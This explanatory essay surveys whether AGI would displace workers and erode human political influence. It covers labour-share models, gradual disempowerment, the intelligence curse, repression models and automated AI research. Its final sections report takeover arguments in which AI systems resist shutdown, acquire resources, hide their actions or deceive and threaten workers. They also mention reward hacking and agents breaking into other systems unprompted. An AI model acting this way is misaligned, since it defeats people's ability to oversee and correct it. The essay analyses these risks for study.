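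Smith takes the comparison with horses seriously. He argues that horses were replaced because they needed city land and human care, which their owners could use more profitably once they had motor vehicles. The equivalent danger for people is that AI companies will bid up the price of energy and land until others cannot afford them. Comparative advantage protects people only if AI is limited by a shortage that does not also limit people. A shortage of chips would meet that condition, and Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. A shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

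*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why AI might not displace people as engines displaced horses. First, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas an AI system might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so people could specialise where the gap was smallest. Second, new technology and equipment would make people more productive, as tractors did for farmers, whereas horses could not use them. Third, people own the machines and can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

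The argument about specialisation is weaker than it looks. Horses could find their own way home and reproduce, which no engine could do, but owners still replaced them because engines were cheaper for the jobs they needed done. Tabarrok himself concedes that people might produce more and still earn less, if AI made their products so plentiful that prices fell faster than output per worker rose.

The elasticity of substitution between people and AI measures how easily one can replace the other. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces workers' share of income if this elasticity is above one, but lowers wages only if it is above about three. Tabarrok reports an elasticity of just under two between more and less skilled workers. If AI could replace people about as easily as those groups can replace each other, it would therefore raise wages while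 reducing workers' share of income. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI that can do every job, but it could well be above three, and for Barnett's perfect substitute it is infinite.

### Work that people want from other people

Machines may never be able to replace people in work that customers want a human being to do. The economist Philip Trammell calls the products of such work human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by human musicians. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he points out that enough automation drives labour's share of income towards zero in every standard model of growth. But those models usually assume that machines can make everything people want, and even a mild taste for human company could reverse the result.

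He illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a person is:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. However much she has, machine-made goods can never give her more than 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods can never give her more than one. Each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. L cannot grow much, because there are only so many people, but K can grow enormously. If L stays at one and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to her, her spending changes like this:

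| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once she has ten units of machine-made goods, another one is worth almost nothing to her, so nearly all her money goes on concerts.

Alex Imas, another economist, thinks something like this is already happening. In *What will be scarce?*, he reports that Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. American farming employed about 40 per cent of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra income on other things. Imas expects AI to make manufactured goods and routine services similarly cheap, and people to spend more on teachers, nurses, therapists and craftsmen whose presence is part of what they sell.

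Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints made by humans and by AI. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-generated one by only 21 per cent. People seem to regard anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. The experiment cannot show how much of their income people would spend on human work in a far richer world. Imas expects labour's share of income to stay well above zero, but he does not predict that it will rise. He is less hopeful for developing countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

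Trammell doubts that human-made goods will be enough. The formula treats machine-made goods as more of the same thing, whereas companies keep inventing new ones. Someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs, but people ended up buying cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of the American soda market in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies brought out new drinks.

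Other things will also stay scarce, including beaches, minerals and patented inventions. Countries may spend without limit on weapons, because each wants more than its rivals have. Human company also takes time. People who spend an evening at a concert miss out on whatever entertainment machines could offer instead, and if that entertainment became good enough, some would skip the concert even if it were free.

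History gives Trammell some support. The labour share has fallen as the United States has grown richer, even though, as Imas says, richer American households already spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. This has happened because companies have found new uses for capital faster than tastes have shifted towards human work. A taste for human work can therefore exist without protecting workers' share, though this does not prove that the labour share would also fall under full automation.

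The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a further problem with Imas and Trammell in June 2026. People would buy services from one another, but they would also buy things from the automated economy, which would not buy human services such as a barista's in return. Money would keep flowing out of the human economy and would return mostly as income from the machines, land and shares that people owned.

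People may also keep jobs checking what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes people deciding what AI should aim for and acting as verifiers of last resort, because mistakes by unsupervised AI can leave a company liable. But it calls the human experience behind these roles a "strictly provisional" advantage, since AI could gain much of that experience from simulations of the world.

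Total pay can rise while the labour share falls, as it has in the United States since the early 2000s. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that even now a further fall in the American labour share would raise average wages, though it could widen inequality and reduce pay in some sectors.

### Who receives the rest

Suppose an economy produces £100 billion before AGI, and AI then multiplies both labour and capital by 100 without any improvement in technology. Under Barnett's formula, output rises to about £6,310 billion.

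| Who receives it | Before AGI | After AGI | Share after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | £60 billion | £38 billion | 0.6% |
| Owners of AI workers | None | £3,748 billion | 59.4% |
| Owners of other capital | £30 billion | £1,893 billion | 30% |
| Landowners | £10 billion | £631 billion | 10% |

The country is 63 times as rich, yet people who live on wages alone have lost more than a third of their income. A worker who also owned an average share of the capital and land would be far better off than before.

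Few people own an average share of wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 per cent owned no company shares. Economists measure such inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

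If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to 0.75, its present level for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Actual inequality could be higher still, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, while the companies that own AI and robots could gain enormously. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are also closed to small investors.

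Inequality could keep growing if machines can replace labour. Rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. In the past, extra capital eventually made labour scarcer and raised wages, which limited how far owners could pull ahead of workers. Replacing labour with machines would remove that limit. Poor countries would also lose an advantage, because much of their growth has come from giving modern equipment to previously unproductive workers.

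Workers' savings still pay for part of the investment in automation. Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which the income from machines and AI is enough to pay for further automation. They find that investors who expect this may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. How much income workers then get from the machines would depend on which assets they had bought by that point and on how governments taxed and shared the returns.

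## Could people lose their influence as machines take over society's work?

If machines earned nearly all of a country's income, most people would rely on laws and taxes for their share of it. That would be safe only while governments kept answering to the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that governments answer to people today partly because they need people's work, and might stop if they no longer needed it. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, as companies, ministries and households handed over one task after another, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer change course.

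Rulers did historically grant rights partly because they needed their subjects, as this argument claims. There is much less evidence that established democracies would withdraw those rights once they no longer needed their citizens. The argument's most extreme conclusion, that people might end up unable to feed themselves, is conjecture.

### The argument step by step

People influence large institutions on purpose when they vote, buy things or complain. They also influence them by being hard to do without. A government that mistreats its nurses may run out of nurses, and a general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd has to wonder whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever existed without it. Their argument has six premises:

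| Premise | How well evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will | Well: many past states served most of their people badly |
| People keep them in line by voting and buying, and also because institutions need their labour, taxes, military service and consent | Fairly well, though historians dispute how much the need mattered |
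| If AI removes the need, people's influence weakens, including the influence of their votes and purchases | Conjecture, with oil-rich states as a rough comparison |
| Competition punishes those who hold back from using AI, even where the results are bad for people | Partly: firms do face this pressure, but laws often limit it |
| A loss of influence in one system weakens people in the others | Partly: single links are familiar, but nobody has measured the whole chain |
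| The losses could become permanent and leave people unable to secure what they need to live | Conjecture |

### Spending and competition

Companies make what people will pay for, so every shopper has a small say in what the economy produces. Suppose wage earners spend £60 billion in an economy that produces £100 billion. If AI then raises output to £1,000 billion and wage earners' spending to £90 billion, they can buy 50 per cent more, but the share of production that serves them drops from 60 to 9 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but have less influence over what the economy produces.

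Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basics such as land, energy and food. If the same wage earners used to spend £30 billion on these basics, and companies competing for farmland and electricity drove prices up fourfold, the basics would cost £120 billion, more than their whole income. Productive machines would cause absolute disempowerment only if governments also stopped protecting people, since a government could reserve farmland or give people money for food.

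Competition is thought to drive the process. A bank that waits for a weekly committee to approve loans will lose customers to one that approves them by AI in seconds, whatever its directors think of human judgement. But a law that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of keeping people in the work. Aviation regulators, for example, require two pilots on large airliners, and airlines compete under that rule. Competition between countries is harder to restrain, because no government can impose such a rule on its rivals. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay by Kulveit, adds that people sometimes think ahead and act against their immediate incentives.

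### Why rulers gave citizens rights

Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, traced citizens' rights largely to war in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers had once hired mercenaries, but as armies grew, they had to take soldiers, money and food from their own populations. People could hide their grain, dodge the tax collector or riot, so rulers bargained with them. In return for taxes and conscripts, rulers accepted parliaments and courts, and eventually pensions and schools. Tilly contrasted these states with many that became independent after 1945, whose armies got weapons and money from foreign allies and had less reason to bargain with anyone at home.

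Later research mostly fits this account. According to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of why elites have shared power, most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Employers also came to need educated workers, which gave the rich a reason to accept universal schooling, although the returns took decades and no single factory owner gained much. But the need for soldiers and workers is not the whole explanation. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, with no plan to conscript them.

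Researchers disagree about how much elites made concessions out of fear of revolt. Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause of democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how frightened a government is. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on how capitalism survives its crises, cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen showing that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was high. It also cites Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the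 socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

Democracies may have lasted because they outperformed dictatorships. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. Dictators have also tended to make worse decisions because they get worse information. AI could help them get better information, and it could do the work of the educated and cooperative population that gave democracies their advantage.

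These findings concern why elites first shared power, not whether they would take it back. There has been one partial test of that. France, Spain, Italy and Germany ended conscription between the 1990s and 2011, when they no longer needed mass armies, and none took away the vote. But they still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and AI might remove the need for both at once.

### The intelligence curse

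Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one funded by oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds its argument on this comparison. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people, so its rulers gain little by educating them or helping them start businesses. Many such countries grow slowly and stay poor, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives, because once machines produce the revenue, spending on schools no longer increases it.

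Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies pushed other countries towards those figures, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly more than $8,000, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who faced a serious threat of revolt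 bought support with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from the effects of AI, because a ruler could withdraw the welfare later, and surveillance and armed drones might make uprisings hopeless.

Several resource-rich countries have stayed democratic. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds and has held multi-party elections since independence in 1966. The party that had governed since then lost the 2024 election and left office. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

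Some economists and political scientists doubt that the resource curse exists. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and kept the profits. There is a similar dispute about economic growth. Frankel (2026) writes in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that oil and gas crowd out manufacturing. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its main examples, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

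On this evidence, AI income would do least harm in countries that were solidly democratic before it arrived. But Norway is a weak test of full automation, because it raises about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country. Even the harshest oil state has needed soldiers who would obey. Controlling an AI company also gives a less secure income than controlling an oilfield, which might help people. An oilfield keeps its value with little effort, whereas an AI company has to keep investing to stay ahead of its rivals.

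### Culture and the links between systems

Until recently, every song, news story and religious belief needed people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this check will weaken as AI produces more of what people read and provides more of their companionship. Ideas could then spread because they suit recommendation software or exploit people's weaknesses, whether or not they benefit anyone.

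This part of the argument is the least tested. In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic accepted that AI could make more appealing stories and companions but did not see how it would deceive everybody about the state of the world. The critic argued that if people were starving while the country built monuments to AI, a politician could win an election by promising to stop building them.

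Kulveit and colleagues reply to objections of this kind by pointing to the links between systems. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for permission to replace officials. The ministry then has fewer people who understand the rules and relies on the company's software to assess the next request. If AI also writes most of the news, voters may hear little about these changes. Each of these steps has precedents, but nobody knows how strongly one loss of influence leads to the next, and the outcome depends heavily on this. If a loss of ten units of influence causes a further loss of five, then two and a half, and so on, the total never exceeds 20. If each loss causes one that is 10 per cent larger, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

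*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the most detailed published critique, argues that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to build up until society collapses. He argues that both scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people form movements, change their minds and react to what they expect to happen. He thinks the worst disruption might even come before AGI, from conflict over its approach, which he calls a "social singularity".

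A scenario in which people lose their influence to machines needs to include resistance, but resistance can fail. In 1830 English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The government transported hundreds of them to Australia, and two years later it gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to labourers. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI could remove that need.

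### Revolt and repression

A formal model by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, includes the conflict that Jedlička found missing. Its society consists of workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. Workers can revolt and seize the capitalists' income, but only if enough of them join in. Each worker has a rough idea of how strong the regime is and decides whether to risk her wage. If revolt has no other costs, the chance that the regime survives is

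(1/β) × (workers' income ÷ capitalists' income)

where β measures how strong the threat of revolt is. Suppose β is 3.25. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, the regime has a 46 per cent chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 20 per cent, the chance falls to 8 per cent.

No single firm considers the risk of revolt when it buys a machine, so firms automate more than is safe for capitalists as a group. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a government that serves only the capitalists. The regime's chance of survival times the capitalists' income equals workers' income divided by β. If the government can only limit automation, the best policy for capitalists is therefore the one that gives workers the highest total pay, and fear of revolt protects workers completely.

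The government has two other options. It can tax everyone and spend the money on public services, which workers would lose if they revolted, or it can pay for repression. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output, but the cost of buying workers' loyalty rises as their wages shrink. The table compares the two for an output of £100, using values from one of the paper's illustrations. In that illustration, repression costs 65 per cent of output and leaves a 5 per cent risk of revolt, and each pound of public services is worth four pounds to workers.

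| Workers' share of income | Policy | Cost to capitalists | Chance that they stay in power | Their expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Public services | £38 | 77% | £32 |
| 20% | Repression | £65 | 95% | £14 |
| Almost zero | Public services | £50 | 62% | £31 |
| Almost zero | Repression | £65 | 95% | £33 |

When workers still earn a fifth of income, capitalists do much better by sharing. Once automation is nearly complete, they do slightly better by repressing, even though repression costs almost two thirds of the country's output. (The table holds output fixed, but in the full model the government also chooses how much to automate, and it automates more under repression.) Inventing new tasks for workers does not change the result. AI could also make repression cheaper, which would strengthen the result.

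With these numbers, if the threat of revolt were weak (β below about 3.0), public services would keep workers quiet cheaply enough for capitalists to prefer them permanently. A stronger threat leads to repression, the reverse of what one might expect from the examples of Bismarck and Oman. Real governments have done both. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would displace them, while the United States found ways to compensate coal miners after strikes in 1902 and 1943.

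The model gives a clear reason why automation could turn a government against its people, but its numbers are illustrative and nobody has estimated them. It also leaves out soldiers who refuse orders and capitalists who would dislike living in a police state. Its winners are people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think there may eventually be nobody in charge.

### Attempts to measure influence

A measure of human influence would help test the argument, but existing attempts mostly measure income. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, Stiefenhofer (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all pay for work, counting what AI earns as pay. He concludes that this power declines exponentially as AI takes over, and calls the decline a mathematical inevitability.

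Stiefenhofer assumes the exponential decline, however, rather than deriving it from data. In his formula, a constant λ determines how fast human wages fall. If AI does half the work and both kinds of pay start from the same scale, people keep 61 per cent of economic power when λ is 1 but only 8 per cent when λ is 5. He also expects the pay of AI labour to approach zero. But when that pay is close to zero, the formula gives people nearly all the power for as long as they do any of the work, which is the opposite of his conclusion. The index also leaves out votes and income from owning the machines.

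*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes a score for people's welfare under different levels of automation. The paper treats initial inequality as fixed, although automation would change it, and acknowledges that the score could look acceptable while the economy was shrinking because people had too little to spend. The score also doesn't measure people's influence. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has described a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much control people are losing. Until such a measure exists, nobody can prove whether people are slowly losing influence.

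### Would people still control machines they own?

The simplest objection is that machines belong to people. Shareholders today do not run the companies they own but still receive the profits. In the debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argued that the same would happen if AI ran the companies. Shareholders would get most of the surplus and could spend it however they liked. Everyone would lose out only if something else took the owners' money, and the critic could not see what would do that.

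One of the paper's co-authors answered that ownership often gives people little real control. He barely knows what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and he suspects that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in their own companies. The critic replied that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people are happy to buy shares. That is true, but it depends on auditors, courts and rival bidders who can tell when managers are cheating. If AI did all of that work too, owners would be relying on some AI systems to check others.

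Ownership also depends on a government that enforces it. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that French nobles had stopped governing their districts but kept their privileges and tax exemptions. Their neighbours came to see the privileges as unjustified, and many nobles lost their estates in the Revolution. People who owned everything and contributed nothing might be in a similar position, although the comparison works only if somebody else wants their property and can take it.

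The critic's case depends on three conditions: AI systems are honest with their makers, they have no rights of their own, and there is no world war. He accepted that any of these conditions would be hard to restore if it failed. The co-author expected the second condition to weaken first. If the law let AI systems own property, human owners would compete with investors that spend nothing on food or retirement.

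So the reply shows only that owners' title to their wealth would be less secure than it looks, not that they would lose it. The objection does not apply to people with no net wealth, who include about a quarter of Americans.

### Could voters act in time?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, argues that voters could guard against gradual disempowerment by passing laws while employers and governments still need people. According to the paper, people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and can direct support to those who lose their jobs.

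In the model in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), each person weighs how automation affects her wages against how it affects the return on her wealth. Because wealth is more concentrated than work, the typical voter depends mainly on wages and chooses less automation than the market would. If votes were distributed by wealth, the country might choose too much. The gap between these two choices widens as wealth becomes more concentrated, so who really decides matters more over time.

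A promise made under pressure may be broken once the pressure ends. *Crisis without Collapse* describes how elites have dealt with this problem in the past. Because a threat of revolution soon passes, people do not trust temporary concessions, so rulers have had to make them lasting through institutions, such as the right to vote or benefits that rise automatically in a recession. This supports acting early, since constitutional rights and public funds are harder to cancel than a yearly payment.

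Even institutions need people to defend them. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to a democracy in which voters tax capital as heavily as they can. Once nearly all income goes to capital, capitalists gain from a coup if the tax rate is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where R is the cost of repression as a fraction of output and χ is the risk that it fails. If repression costs 65 per cent of output and fails 5 per cent of the time, they put up with taxes of up to 67 per cent. If AI surveillance cut the cost to 20 per cent, they would put up with only 24 per cent. The model assumes that capitalists can act together and that no one else can stop them, neither of which is certain.

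Democracies have also become less secure. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a breakdown. AI did not cause these failures, but they show that people who have the vote can lose it.

Voters may also not see the problem as urgent. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, many people fear that AI will take their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect, and answers change with the survey's wording. Opinion could shift quickly if unemployment rose. But if people lost influence while their incomes were growing, as in relative disempowerment, there might never be a crisis to provoke them.

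### Would aligned AI warn people?

Several participants in the debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* argue that people could drift into disaster only if their AI systems were misaligned. If the systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them for help. For example, someone could ask what will happen if her country keeps automating its ministries. If the AI system predicts that she will lose her influence, she could ask what she can do about it, and it could suggest a plan, perhaps including new ways for people to cooperate.

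Another participant was torn between this argument and what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". People want things that conflict, such as a safe future and not having to think about unpleasant subjects. An AI system that follows the second wish still does what its user wants, even if she ends up worse off. Developers could build systems that push people towards wiser choices, but then the developers would decide what counts as wise, and the systems would steer their users.

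Kulveit and colleagues add that most AI will work for companies and governments, whose aims differ from those of the people inside them. A company's AI system might serve the company perfectly and never mention the risk that people could lose their influence. A system under government supervision might politely explain that risk but refuse to help organise resistance to the government.

Some people would take good advice even if most did not, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that this would limit the damage. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence over the future, while people hold 99 per cent and spend only a tenth of theirs on it. AI would end up with about 9 per cent of the influence, which would be a serious loss but not a total one. However, a commenter who cited Christiano conceded that human influence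 might shrink a hundredfold if only 1 per cent of people listened to their advisers.

Good representatives may not be enough if the people they represent are weak. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes a comment that compares humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates, who understand the danger from other people in the city who care only about growth and security. The advocates still have to win the argument against people who want the forest. Honest advice would make gradual disempowerment less likely because people would see it coming, but it would not restore the bargaining power they had when others needed their work.

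### Would power pass to a few people instead of AI?

The critic who expected shareholders to keep their money thought AI was likely to concentrate power, but in human hands. He asked for a simple scenario, plausible at every step, in which AI systems ended up in control and people slowly starved, rather than one in which shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians took charge.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the same pressures would apply to a small elite. A dictator who lets AI command his army because his rivals do the same has to rely on reports that only AI can check. Japan's emperors kept their throne for centuries while shoguns governed in their name. Unlike the shoguns, though, an AI system loyal to the dictator would not seek to govern. It seems that AI would end up in charge instead of a small elite only if alignment also failed, or if rivalry left even the winners with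 no real choices. The co-author who answered the critic said he cared about gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made an AI takeover more likely.

Most people would lose their influence whether an elite ruled or no human being was in charge. But a ruling elite would presumably keep some human beings alive, and past elites have died, quarrelled or lost power. One participant in the debate put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment at about 40 per cent, four times his figure for a direct takeover by scheming AI. The 40 per cent included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, so it does not show how likely he thought it was that no human being would be in charge.

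## Could machines take control while most people still have jobs?

An AI takeover, unlike gradual disempowerment, does not depend on AI replacing people in most kinds of work. It would require AI systems that had goals their makers did not intend and were capable of gaining power, and overseers who failed to notice or could not stop them. This could happen while unemployment stayed at 4 per cent. The automation of AI research matters most, and that field employs too few people to show up in national statistics.

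By late 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of the research and development at one top company, and AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. The break-ins make parts of the takeover argument more credible. But the agents seem to have been trying to complete tasks people had given them, and there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power.

### The takeover argument

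In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also have a use for more computers, and for money to buy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, but that nearly all such systems would share some intermediate goals. These include staying in operation, keeping their present final goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources, because these would help with almost any final goal.

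An AI system can have a reason to stay on without having any instinct for survival. Suppose it can reach nine outcomes if it stays on and only one if someone switches it off. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, the top-ranked one will require it to stay on nine times out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. They assumed a system that chooses perfectly and has a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers train real systems towards particular behaviour, so nine in ten is not an estimate for any actual AI.

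Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, set out the whole argument as separate premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They can also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Somewhat simplified, the premises are:

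1. People will become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look good enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, which Carlsmith puts at more than a trillion dollars.
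5. People will fail to correct this, and it will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Unintended goals are hard to avoid because developers do not directly program a modern AI system's goals. They reward it for results, and training strengthens whatever produced them. Suppose a company rewards an AI customer service agent each time a complaint is closed. The agent might learn to solve people's problems, or it might learn to make complaining so tedious that they give up. Both habits would earn the same reward unless the company checked with customers whether their problems had been solved.

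A company might use a flawed AI system if it was profitable and rivals were using theirs. But people usually correct a dangerous technology after its first accidents. For correction to fail, the AI systems would have to hide what they were doing, act too fast for anyone to respond, or become so useful or well protected that nobody could switch them off. A disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage would still not be a takeover if people could shut down the systems responsible.

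### Why a takeover does not need mass unemployment

None of Carlsmith's premises is about employment. A company can reward an AI system for the wrong thing without laying anyone off, and the system's reasons to avoid being shut down are the same whatever the unemployment rate. Seizing power also doesn't require the ability to do most jobs. Army officers can overthrow a government by occupying some ministries, barracks and television studios, while most people carry on with their usual work. Similarly, an AI system that was very good at hacking and persuasion but couldn't do plumbing might be able to take control while plumbers still had jobs.

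An AI system that took control would still need human workers until robots could do the same work. AI runs on electricity from power stations that people maintain and on chips that people help to make, so a system that harmed those people too early would soon stop working. It would have to get them to keep working by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. Workers would therefore have some leverage if they could act together and knew that AI was in control. Because AI would need their work, a takeover might leave most people in their jobs for years. Samuel Butler imagined something similar in 1863, when he described people spending their working lives tending the machines that ruled them.

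### Automating AI research

Replacing a few thousand AI researchers could matter more for human control than replacing millions of clerks, because the researchers' work improves the AI that replaces them. If the leading companies together employed 20,000 researchers and dismissed them all, the American unemployment rate would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first year's work makes its software twice as efficient. The same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the larger workforce will finish the second in nine months and the third in less than seven, and progress will keep speeding up until something else runs short. But if each doubling takes three times as much research, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress will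 slow down.

Computers for experiments may run short first, since better software does not by itself provide more of them. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for the overall pace of progress to double. If the same relationship held at every scale, twice as many researchers would raise the pace by only 47 per cent. The second doubling in the faster example would then take slightly over a year instead of nine months, and each later one would take a little longer still.

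A modest change in the assumptions can therefore turn an explosion into a slowdown. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track this, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their compute. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) brings together results from Anthropic and OpenAI:

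| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| The same for tasks that would take 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be compared with each other. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. It gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and some of the ratings come from Claude. OpenAI estimates how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in, but only for tasks that researchers chose to give them. If a researcher handed over a fifth of her two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46 per cent success rate would mean agents had completed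 about 9 per cent of all her tasks of that length. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise could come from better choices about what to hand over.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output. But running time doesn't measure output, because an agent can spend hours on a bad idea.

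People still made the main decisions. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. High-level planning was a tiny part of what agents did, and people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

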